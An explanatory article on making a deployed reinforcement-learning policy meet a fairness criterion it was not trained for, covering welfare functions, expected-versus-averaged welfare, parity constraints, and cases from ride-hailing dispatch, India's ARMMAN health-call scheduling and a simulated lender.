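# Making a deployed reinforcement-learning policy meet a fairness preference it was not trained for

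## What is a trained policy, and what does it mean to adapt one after deployment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots and match taxi drivers with passengers. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action based on a description of the current situation. Training usually optimises the policy for a single score. A problem arises when, after the policy is deployed, the people affected by its decisions want something that the score doesn't measure, such as a fairer split of the benefits.

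### States, actions and rewards

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre et al., 2023) describes the system that the ride-hailing company Lyft uses to pair drivers with riders. The model follows a single driver. The state is the information the system considers at a given moment: the driver's location, the time, and nearby supply and demand. The action is to take a particular request or to stay idle for a while. The reward is the number the system receives after the action, here the driver's dollar earnings from the trip, or zero for idling. The driver is then in a new state, at the passenger's destination, and the cycle repeats. The environment is everything outside the decision-making program, in this case the city with its traffic and people.

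An episode is one run of such steps from a start to an end, like a single game of chess. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, and it usually includes discounting, which gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner.

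Even when a policy affects only one person, its training objective already contains a judgement about which outcomes matter, because the discount factor γ gives later outcomes less weight. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, consider a plan that brings a benefit B now and an unavoidable penalty C after d steps. The plan scores higher than a safe alternative worth nothing whenever B > γᵈC. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives after 500 steps counts as about 0.66, so a benefit of 1 today outweighs it.

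A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The value function V(s) is the average return from following the policy from state s onwards. The action-value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. Suppose a driver can take a $15 trip to a quiet suburb, where the rest of the shift would bring in another $20, or a $12 trip to an airport short of drivers, where it would bring in $30. Ignoring discounting, the action-values are 35 and 42, so the $12 trip is the better choice. Such cases are common in dispatching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that sending a driver to one request changes where drivers are later, so always minimising the pickup distance can leave a region short of cars a few minutes afterwards.

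### The policy as a neural network

For a tiny problem, a table with one row per state can hold the whole policy. A city has far too many states for a table. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. The network takes a state as input and outputs either action probabilities or action-values. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each meant to raise the expected return.

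Three algorithms recur in research on fair policies:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns action-values and takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random choices while it is still learning.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy alongside a "critic" that estimates the value function, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also raises the probability of actions that beat expectations, but limits how far any one update can move the policy.

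DQN produces a score for each action, whereas the other two produce probabilities. A standard way to convert scores to probabilities is to divide each score by a "temperature" and make the action's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. The temperature sets how strongly the policy favours the highest-scoring action. In a table in *Reinforcement Learning*, at temperature 1, scores of 4.9 and 5.1 become probabilities of 45% and 55%, while scores of 8 and 2 become nearly 100% and 0%.

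### One number or several

The rewards so far have been scalar, meaning a single number at each step. Most real decisions affect several interests, which someone has to combine into that number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers typically do this for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. They assign a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to unmet irrigation demand. They then train a policy and adjust the numbers if they don't like how it behaves. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the engineers guessing at trade-offs that a government should make.

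When the interests belong to different users of one system, the usual practice is to add them up. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, warn that maximising this sum may sacrifice some users. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports such a total for a deployed system. It found that a new dispatcher at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi beat its baseline in larger cities on total driver income, trip completion rate and driver answer rate. Total driver income could rise by the same amount whether every driver gained a little or a few gained a lot.

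A vector reward is a list with one entry for each stakeholder, meaning each person, group or interest whose outcome depends on the policy's actions. Adding up these lists over an episode gives the return vector. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the scalar training reward is the sum of the entries. The vector cannot be recovered from this sum, since a reward of 10 could come from (10, 0) or (5, 5).

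Researchers disagree about whether the separate entries are necessary. The "reward hypothesis" holds that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single scalar signal. Meinert and colleagues counter with a result by Skalse and Abate that, for most tasks with several objectives or with sensitivity to risk, no scalar reward that depends only on the current step can represent the task. Scalar rewards are still adequate for many problems, but using one doesn't show that the designers captured every trade-off they cared about.

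### A dispatcher with two districts

The smallest case that shows the problem has two stakeholders and two actions. A dispatcher serves two districts and chooses once per episode whether to concentrate its vehicles in the first district or share them between both.

| Action | First district | Second district | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Share | 4 | 5 | 9 |

With a single step there is nothing to discount, so each action-value under the summed reward is the sum in the last column. If the policy concentrates with probability p, its average total is 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p. This rises with p, so training pushes p towards 1. As it does, the second district's average, 5(1 − p), falls towards zero, and the training signal does not show the loss.

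Always sharing would lower the total by only one unit and give the second district five. But the policy with the higher total is optimal, however small the margin. If the totals were 10 and 9.99, the policy with 10 would still be optimal, though training might take longer to find it.

### What can change after deployment

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) notes that agents typically stop learning once they are deployed. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, for instance, learned by playing against itself and then competed with its parameters fixed. Azagirre and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier ride-hailing systems, where engineers trained a model on historical data, ran it for an extended period while collecting new data, and then repeated the process. Lyft's system is an exception because it updates in real time. Continued learning would not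 help the second district, though, because a dispatcher that keeps learning from 10 and 9 will only settle more firmly on concentrating.

The environment changes when the same action starts to have different results. If a bridge closes and concentrating now yields (6, 0), sharing becomes the better choice even when judged by the old sum. The task changes when the policy gets a different job, such as carrying parcels instead of passengers. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics study, covers both changes to a robot's body or surroundings, which shift the environment's dynamics, and new goals, which shift the reward. Research on agents that keep learning concentrates on these cases. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most general formulation lets every part of the problem vary over time, but benchmarks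 often vary only the rewards and the dynamics.

A request for fairness changes the criterion, the rule by which people judge the outcomes, but not the streets or the job. Concentrating still yields (10, 0) and sharing still yields (4, 5), but a regulator now ranks the second outcome above the first. Hayes and colleagues explicitly distinguish the decision problem, which stays stationary, from the preferences outside it, which change.

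A new criterion can sometimes be treated formally as a new task. If the regulator counts the second district double, sharing scores 14 against 10, and an engineer can write those numbers into a new reward function. Distinguishing a new criterion from a new task is still useful, because what is already known about each action's effect on each district stays true. An engineer can therefore rescore old records, whereas a closed bridge would have made them misleading. Also, many fairness criteria are welfare functions, which score the whole return vector and may not break down into a reward for each step.

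### What an adapter has to work with

The policy as originally trained on a scalar reward is the base policy. Adapting it means changing its behaviour to suit the new criterion while giving up as little as possible of what it already does well. *Residual-MPPI* (2024), a paper on robot control, uses the name "policy customization" for much the same aim. If nobody may alter the parameters any more, the base policy is a frozen policy, and the adaptation has to happen outside the network. How much an adapter can do depends on what is within reach:

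- The policy's action probabilities. An adapter who can feed in a state and read off the probabilities can alter them before the system acts. With DQN the adapter gets action-values and converts them.
- The parameters. Further training of the network requires them, and a customer who rents a policy from a vendor may never get them.
- The vector reward. Someone has to measure what each stakeholder receives, because a log of 10s and 9s contains no trace of the second district. Owning the system does not guarantee good measurements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that DiDi held back one proposed addition to its dispatcher from large-scale use because the production infrastructure had no simple way to query global performance in real time.
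- Past data. Records of states, actions and rewards are cheap to reuse, but a dispatcher that always concentrates leaves no record of sharing. For this reason Siddique, Li and colleagues mix a few random actions into the base policy's behaviour when they collect data.
- A simulator. It allows experiments that no real passenger has to sit through. Its accuracy is another matter, since Azagirre and colleagues note that complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics is unavailable in real ride-hailing.

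Few methods need all five. The method Siddique and colleagues proposed in 2026 uses the action probabilities, the vector reward and a batch of data from the base policy, and does not change the parameters.

There are four broad ways to respond to a preference that arrives after training. Retraining starts again with the new criterion as the objective, as Siddique and colleagues did in 2020 to produce fair versions of DQN, A2C and PPO. Fine-tuning continues training from the base policy's parameters. It has to account for the old objective too, because in *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) a policy tuned only on an added reward struggled to maintain its original task. Steering, or policy shaping, leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the action probabilities when the policy chooses an action. Preparing in advance means training for preferences that nobody has stated yet. *On Preference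 Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this, training a set of policies with different trade-offs or training one policy that takes the preference as an input.

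## What does it mean for a policy to be fair to its stakeholders?

A regulator who ranks (4, 5) above (10, 0) has compared only two outcomes, but a deployed policy produces many return vectors, so an engineer needs a rule that can rank any two of them. A welfare function does this by turning each return vector into a single score. Economists and philosophers have argued over such functions for more than a century, and reinforcement learning researchers have taken most of theirs from that debate.

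### Five welfare functions

The table shows how five common functions score the dispatcher's two actions. v₁ to vₙ are the returns of n stakeholders, and v₍₁₎ to v₍ₙ₎ are the same returns sorted from lowest to highest.

| Welfare function | Formula | Concentrate (10, 0) | Share (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | v₁ + … + vₙ | 10 | 9 |
| Minimum | v₍₁₎ | 0 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 4.47 |
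| Generalised p-mean, here with p = 1/2 | ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p) | 2.5 | 4.49 |
| Generalised Gini (GGF), here with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎ | 3.33 | 4.33 |

The sum counts every unit of return equally, whoever receives it, while the minimum counts only the worst-off stakeholder. In *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) explain the contrast by imagining someone who designs a society and then has to live in it. A designer who will get a random place should maximise the average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum, but one who will get the worst place should maximise the minimum. However, maximising the minimum can direct all the effort to a stakeholder who is very hard to help. Raising a remote third district from 0 to 0.1 would count as an improvement even if the other two districts lost nearly everything they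 had.

The remaining functions lie between these extremes. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. The generalised p-mean is a family of functions indexed by a parameter p, which *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lets run from minus infinity to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives Nash welfare, and minus infinity gives the minimum return. Lowering p puts more emphasis on the low returns.

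GGF sorts the returns and gives the lowest one the largest weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, concentrating (returns of 0 and 10) scores 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.33, and sharing (returns of 4 and 5) scores 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 5 = 4.33. Each weight is half the one before, as in Siddique and colleagues' 2020 experiments. Under this scheme, the weights become very unequal when there are many stakeholders. One of those experiments divided bandwidth among 16 computers, which gives the worst-off computer a weight of about one half and the best-off about 1/65,000. Equal weights turn GGF into the average. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other special cases, including the minimum, which has a weight of 1 on the lowest return and 0 on the rest.

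GGF sorts stakeholders' returns, which is meaningful only if they are in comparable units. Nash welfare doesn't need comparable units, because multiplying one stakeholder's returns by a constant multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated agent that gathers gold, gems and swords. When they scaled up the reward for swords, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while an agent trained on Nash welfare kept roughly the same balance.

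### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

Siddique and colleagues require a fair solution to have three properties, which give a way to compare the functions in the table.

Efficiency means choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no alternative is better for some stakeholder without being worse for another. Maximizing the minimum does not guarantee this, because (4, 5) and (4, 50) both score 4.

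Impartiality means that the score does not depend on who gets which return, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) score the same. This assumes that all stakeholders have an equal claim. If the second district has ten times as many residents as the first, someone has to decide whether the stakeholders are districts or residents before impartiality can be usefully applied.

Equity, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, requires the score to rise when some return moves from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one, provided the amount moved is less than the gap between their returns. Moving one unit between the districts turns (10, 0) into (9, 1). GGF rises from 3.33 to 3.67 and Nash welfare from 0 to 3, but the sum stays at 10. The sum therefore fails equity, because a transfer that loses nothing never changes it. Cousins and colleagues use a weaker version, which requires only that such a transfer never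 lower the score. The sum satisfies that version, so only the strict one distinguishes it from the functions people propose as fairer.

GGF has all three properties. Its weights are positive, so any gain raises the score. It sorts the returns, so it doesn't matter which stakeholder gets which return. Its weights decrease from the lowest return to the highest, so an extra unit of return raises the score more when it goes to a worse-off stakeholder. Nash welfare has all three properties as long as every return is positive, but the returns (10, 0) and (20, 0) both score zero, even though the first stakeholder gains. Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each return in their experiments to avoid this.

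The three properties do not determine whether sharing scores higher than concentrating. GGF with weights 0.55 and 0.45 satisfies all three, yet it scores concentrating at 4.5 and sharing at 4.45. For the dispatcher, sharing scores higher only when the larger weight exceeds 5/9. The p-mean is similarly sensitive to p, with concentrating scoring higher than sharing at p = 0.9 (4.63 to 4.50) but lower at p = 0.8. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can produce dramatically different policies. A request to "be fair" is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses these numbers, and an engineer who picks them for convenience is making a decision that belongs to the stakeholders or the regulator.

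Some popular ideas of fairness do not fit this framework. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) excludes threshold fairness, which counts how many people exceed a baseline. The count changes in jumps, so it gives no direction to training methods that improve a policy in small steps. It can also reward inequality, since with a baseline of 6, concentrating puts one district above the baseline and sharing puts none.

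### Averaging before or after scoring

When a policy or its environment is random, the return vector G varies between episodes, and the policy can be scored in two ways. Welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]), averages each stakeholder's return over many episodes and then applies the welfare function W. Expected welfare, E[W(G)], applies W to each episode's return vector and then averages the results. Research papers usually call these "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns", respectively. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the two scores are equal for linear welfare functions, such as the sum, but can lead to different best policies for nonlinear ones.

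The difference appears when the dispatcher can randomise. Suppose it concentrates with probability 1/11 and shares otherwise. The first district averages 1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 4 ≈ 4.55, and the second averages 10/11 × 5 ≈ 4.55.

| Policy | Average returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concentrate | (10, 0) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Concentrate with probability 1/11 | (4.55, 4.55) | 4.55 | 4.24 |
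| Always share | (4, 5) | 4.33 | 4.33 |

The mixture is the best policy available under welfare of expected returns, but under expected welfare it scores 1/11 × 3.33 + 10/11 × 4.33 = 4.24, which is less than always sharing scores.

Jensen's inequality explains the gap. A function is concave if its value at an average of several points is never below the average of its values at those points. For any concave welfare function W, E[W(G)] ≤ W(E[G]), and GGF is concave. It gives the 2/3 weight to the worst-off district, which is the second when the dispatcher concentrates and the first when it shares. Scoring each episode separately penalises both shortfalls, but averaging first lets them cancel. If the same district were worst off in every episode, GGF would apply the same weights throughout and the two criteria would agree exactly.

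The right criterion depends on whether good episodes make up for bad ones. Hayes and colleagues recommend averaging first when people benefit from many runs of a policy, and scoring first when only one run matters to them. If an episode is one working day, the mixture leaves the second district without vehicles on about 33 days a year. Its residents may accept that, because they receive 5 vehicles to the first district's 4 on every other day, and the two districts receive equal numbers over the year. If an episode is a flood evacuation, vehicles sent the next year don't help residents who had none during the flood. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result and not the average over patients.

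Researchers disagree about whether to use expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns by default. Fan and colleagues favour expected welfare because a policy can look fair when returns are averaged first, yet be unfair in every episode. For example, a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability has average returns of (0.5, 0.5), so the Nash welfare of its expected returns is 0.5, but the Nash welfare of each episode is zero. A policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5 scores slightly lower on welfare of expected returns but much higher on expected welfare. In their 2026 paper on steering frozen policies, Siddique and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment. Neither measure suits every application. A lottery repeated daily between the same two people is a reasonable way to share something indivisible,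 but a lottery held only once leaves one of them with nothing.

Welfare of expected returns and expected welfare are also easy to confuse in practice. Siddique and colleagues name the first as their objective, but they reward each step by the amount it raises the welfare of the running totals. Over an episode, those increases add up to the welfare of the final return vector, so maximising their average maximises expected welfare. Their theorem treats the two objectives as equivalent, but they differ whenever the ranking of stakeholders changes between episodes. For evaluation, they average the return vectors before computing welfare. A method trained this way could therefore miss the dispatcher's 1/11 mixture, even though the mixture would score best in evaluation.

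Expected welfare is also harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues proved that even finding a policy within a certain constant factor of the best expected Nash welfare is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a decision problem in which each state is an item and each action gives that item to one user. By contrast, efficient methods can find the randomised policy that maximises the Nash welfare of expected returns in problems small enough to write down as a table. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) identified no work in its field that used expected welfare, although it described the criterion as more appropriate for many real situations.

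### Why a single action cannot be judged alone

In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always a best policy that picks one definite action in each state, whatever the starting point. Cousins and colleagues use three small decision problems to show that this is not always true when the objective is welfare. In each problem, the aim is to maximise the lower of two stakeholders' expected returns.

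In the first case, the policy repeatedly chooses between an action that gives the two stakeholders rewards of (1, 0) and one that gives them (0, 1). A policy that always takes the same action gives one stakeholder nothing. The best stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) chooses each action with probability 1/2.

The next problem adds a compromise action that gives each stakeholder a reward of 2/3. The best policy always takes this action, since tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives each stakeholder an average of only 1/2 per step. But the policy that is best for either stakeholder alone never takes the compromise. So a fair policy need not be a mix of policies that each serve one stakeholder, and data gathered by those policies might not include the most important action.

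The last problem gives one stakeholder a head start before the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1) begins. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the first stakeholder starts with 3, the later rewards are worth 9 in total. The fair policy then chooses (1, 0) with probability 1/3 and (0, 1) with probability 2/3, which gives each stakeholder an expected total of 6. If the second stakeholder had the head start, the probabilities would be reversed, even though the policy would be choosing in the same state.

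Siddique and colleagues found the same dependence in 2020 and noted that a policy that is optimal from the starting state can look wrong from a state it reaches later, which gives its operator a reason to abandon it halfway. They also proved that this problem disappears if the criterion is the long-run average reward per step and the policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states it eventually leaves for good. Under those conditions, a one-off head start doesn't affect the average.

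One decision is therefore weak evidence for anyone auditing a policy. If the dispatcher sends every vehicle to the first district one day, it could be following either the 1/11 mixture or the original policy, which always does this. An auditor needs to see the action probabilities or a long record, and to know where the episodes began.

Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any given start, some stationary random policy maximizes the welfare of expected returns. Such a policy needs no memory of how each stakeholder has fared so far. This is because expected returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A stationary policy can match the frequencies of any history-dependent policy by taking actions in the same proportions in each state. The lemma holds for any welfare function that rises with the returns, including GGF.

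Maximizing expected welfare can require a policy that remembers past rewards. Fan and colleagues describe a problem in which one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The policy must then choose one user to leave out and give 1 to each of the others. A policy with memory can leave out the user who has already benefited, so everyone ends with 1. A stationary policy has no record of who that was, so it guesses right with probability 1/n. If it guesses wrong, someone ends with zero and the episode's Nash welfare is zero. With ten users, the expected Nash welfare is 1 with memory and 0.1 without.

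### Parity, guarantees and individual treatment

Welfare functions are one way to express fairness, and rules about how groups are treated are another. Much of the law is about discrimination between groups. Reuel and Ma (2024) note in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that developers in many countries must ensure that their systems do not discriminate by gender, race or religion. A rule about groups is closer to that duty than a weighted sum of returns is.

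Parity constraints require groups to fare about equally. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, work out several versions for hiring and fraud detection. Statistical parity compares how often each group receives the favourable decision:

|P(hired | group g) − P(hired | group h)|

Demographic parity compares the rates at which a policy selects people from different groups, and a difference of zero means exact parity. An auditor can compute this difference from the decisions alone. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified candidates only, which is often closer to what people mean by fair hiring. But it requires knowing who was qualified, and an employer never finds out how rejected candidates would have performed. Similarly, fraud investigators check the transactions that the system flags and learn little about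 the rest. Timing also matters, because a fraud detector may see customers from different continents at different hours, and comparing them requires a window long enough to include them all.

The standard objection to parity is that it can make every group worse off. Suppose the dispatcher had a third action with returns of (3, 3). If it had to give both districts equal returns in every episode, it would choose (3, 3) over the (4, 5) from sharing, which is better for both. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, observe that maximising the minimum avoids this. If some outcome gives every group x, the highest achievable minimum is at least x, so maximising the minimum gives every group at least x. A method by Viviano and Bradic, described in *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), considers parity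 only after efficiency. It discards every policy that could be improved for one group without harming another, then picks the least unfair of those that remain.

A minimum guarantee sets a floor for each group's return and maximises the total subject to it. With a floor of 4, the dispatcher may concentrate with probability at most 1/5, which gives average returns of (5.2, 4) and a total of 9.2. A regulator can write the floor into a licence and check that it is met. Reuel and Ma describe how Claure and colleagues guaranteed each worker in teams of people and robots a minimum rate of selection. Without it, the system would give nearly all the tasks to the strongest worker, who might burn out while the others lost motivation. The floor is hard to choose, and the dispatcher cannot meet one above 4.55. Any return above the floor can also go to whichever district is easiest to serve.

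A guarantee can also hold on average but fail in individual episodes. The dispatcher that concentrates one time in five meets a floor of 4 on average, yet the second district gets nothing in a fifth of the episodes. Eaton and colleagues face the same problem because their solution is a random mixture of policies, and individual policies in the mixture may violate the guarantees badly. They address it by counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot offset a shortfall under another. Under this rule, the dispatcher could never concentrate. They also address overlapping groups, because a guarantee for each race and each gender does not protect every combination of the two. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations.

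Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. In the version that Cimpean and colleagues use, the difference between two people's action probabilities must not exceed a measure of how different the people are. Group rules don't ensure this, because a company can hire men and women at equal rates and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. However, individual fairness does not guarantee equal outcomes across groups. Somebody also has to define "similar", and much of the disagreement about fairness is over that definition.

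These notions can conflict. Reuel and Ma report a definition by Jabbari and colleagues under which a learner may choose one action more often than another only if its long-term reward is higher. Concentrating has a summed reward of 10 and sharing has 9, so the definition permits a dispatcher that always concentrates and forbids the mixture that shares ten times out of eleven. The definition protects actions from arbitrary neglect, which makes sense when each action is a candidate for a job. It doesn't suit a dispatcher whose actions are ways of dividing vehicles between districts, because the districts are what need protection.

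### What the coefficient of variation leaves out

Papers on fair reinforcement learning often report the coefficient of variation (CV) as a summary of inequality. It is the spread of the stakeholders' returns divided by their mean, and lower values mean more equal returns. Reuel and Ma give the formula as

CV = √( Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² / (n − 1) ) / v̄

where v̄ is the mean return. For the dispatcher, CV is 1.41 when it concentrates and 0.16 when it shares.

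The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the stakeholders' returns divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes results comparable across tasks with different reward scales, but it removes information about how well off the stakeholders are. Returns of (1, 1) have a CV of zero, so they count as fairer than (4, 5) even though both stakeholders receive less. A policy can therefore lower its CV by reducing the better-off stakeholder's return without giving the other any more.

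CV also barely reflects how the worst-off stakeholder fares when there are many others. Suppose 99 people receive 10 each and one receives nothing. The CV is 0.10, lower than that of the dispatcher's sharing policy, under which everyone receives something. GGF with halving weights, by contrast, gives this outcome a score of about 5, compared with 10 if the last person had also received 10.

Even with a handful of stakeholders, CV can improve while the worst-off gain nothing. In one of the 2026 experiments by Siddique and colleagues, an agent collected three kinds of resource in a maze. Steering its DQN policy lowered the CV from 0.75 to 0.58. The most-collected resource fell from 231 to 184, the middle one rose from about 55 to 103, and the least-collected one fell from 0.31 to 0.25. Moving returns from the top to the middle is a Pigou-Dalton transfer, so GGF would reward it as well. To see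 whether anyone was left with nothing, a reader has to check the minimum return itself.

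## Why do fairness preferences become known only after training?

A welfare function needs weights, and often nobody chooses them until the policy is in use. In their 2026 paper on steering frozen policies, Siddique and colleagues give several reasons for this, including new regulation and clients who want different kinds of fairness, but they don't describe a real example of either. The best-documented case is a telephone health programme in India, where staff objected to the priorities of a policy that was already being used to choose whom to call.

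### Who gets a health worker's call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that roughly 22% stop listening within three months. A personal call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. A system called SAHELI began scheduling these calls in April 2022, and its developers say it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

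SAHELI models the problem as a "restless multi-armed bandit". Each mother is a separate decision problem with two states (engaged or not) and two actions (call or don't call). "Restless" means that her state can change even in a week when nobody calls. She counts as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. The reward is 1 if she is engaged and 0 otherwise. The policy may call at most K mothers a week.

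Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers at once is computationally intractable, so SAHELI ranks them by a score called the Whittle index and calls the K mothers with the highest scores. A mother's index is the smallest bonus that, if added to the reward whenever the policy does not call her, would make calling and not calling her equally good.

If only the following week mattered, this would mean calling the mothers whose chance of listening rises most. Suppose a call raises one mother's chance from 30% to 60% and a poorer mother's from 30% to 50%. The first mother gets the call because her gain is 0.3 and the poorer mother's is 0.2. If the reward counted the poorer mother's listening double, her gain would be 0.4 and she would get the call. So the 0-or-1 reward already includes a decision about fairness, which is to value a week of listening equally for every mother.

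The method works when judged by that reward. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, it reduced the cumulative drop in engagement by 32% compared with making no calls, while calling mothers in rotation reduced it by 5%.

### What ARMMAN's staff objected to

Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that the algorithm gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk (*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*). ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. A 2021 deployment with the 0-or-1 reward had 71 calls a week for 2,127 mothers in Mumbai. Its records show that a large share of the calls went to mothers with scores of 0 or 1, who usually have other sources of help.

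The researchers turned this complaint into an instruction to move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3, derived new rewards from it and simulated the next ten weeks. In the simulation, calls shifted strongly towards high-risk mothers, who listened more, while calls and listening fell in other groups. This was a secondary analysis of existing records, so no real mother's calls changed.

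Evidence that ARMMAN's priorities keep changing is thinner. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes retuning the policy for disadvantaged groups as a persistent challenge, especially when the programme enters new regions. The study represented changing priorities with 16 written requests, such as one favouring the oldest mothers, and tested them in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. A policy trained on the old reward averaged 0.57 on a scale where random calling scores 0 and a policy trained for the request scores 1. That suggests a change of priorities would matter, but it isn't evidence that one took place. This study and Kim and colleagues' experiment with a portfolio of policies on ARMMAN data were also secondary analyses with no live deployment.

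### Disagreement, different clients and people nobody asked

Even within one organisation, people can want the same calls to go to different groups. Kim and colleagues give the example of staff who have to balance a preference for older mothers against one for low-income mothers. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Balancing Act* that changing a reward to suit one preference can affect subpopulations very differently, and in their method the user chooses a welfare function to settle the trade-off. This is one way that preferences come late, because a manager who asks for more calls to older mothers then has to decide how much other groups may lose, and may never have thought about that before.

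When one policy serves several clients, its developer may not know all of them at training time. Jain and colleagues, whose data came from one city, predict that service call managers in different Indian states will give different feedback, because outcomes vary with local advocacy and cultural norms. In a hypothetical example from Rateike, Valera and Forré's *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a bank may want the highest possible profit, while a non-profit lender may only need enough to keep its programme going.

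Changes in law and social expectations are the least well-documented reason. Siddique and colleagues give a plausible but hypothetical example of a regulator who demands compliance before retraining is feasible.

Finally, the people affected may never have had a say. ARMMAN asks mothers at registration for their preferred language and call times, but in the study by Jain and colleagues, a manager gives the feedback about who should get calls. The mothers might raise points that the manager's categories miss. For example, the risk score contains no medical information, so an educated, better-off mother with her own phone counts as low risk even if she has had several miscarriages.

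### How a fair rule can become unfair

Some harms develop only after a policy is trained, as people respond to its decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated lender, 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Their starting wealth comes from a standard income dataset in which men are better off. At each step, some people apply for loans. If a borrower repays, the borrower becomes wealthier and the lender earns interest. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the money and the borrower gains nothing.

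How often a group applies depends on its wealth and its past approvals:

λ = f(μ) + 0.3 Σ e^(−2(t − tⱼ))

Here λ is the group's application rate, μ is its average wealth, f increases as that wealth rises relative to the population's, and the sum runs over the times tⱼ of past approvals. Each approval raises the rate by 0.3 at first, and this increase decays to about 0.04 after one time unit, so a group that stops getting loans soon applies less. Men start wealthier than women, which gives them a higher application rate from the beginning. Palit and colleagues nevertheless argue that any asymmetry between the two groups must come from the policy, because both have the same settings of 0.3 and 2.

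The lender maximises profit, with or without a fairness penalty. One penalty, based on the equal opportunity rule, is for the difference between men's and women's approval rates among creditworthy applicants. Another is for the difference in average wealth. The results below are for a learning algorithm that takes the population's response into account, averaged over ten runs, each with 1,000 episodes of training and 3,000 of deployment.

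| Lender's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit and equal approval rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

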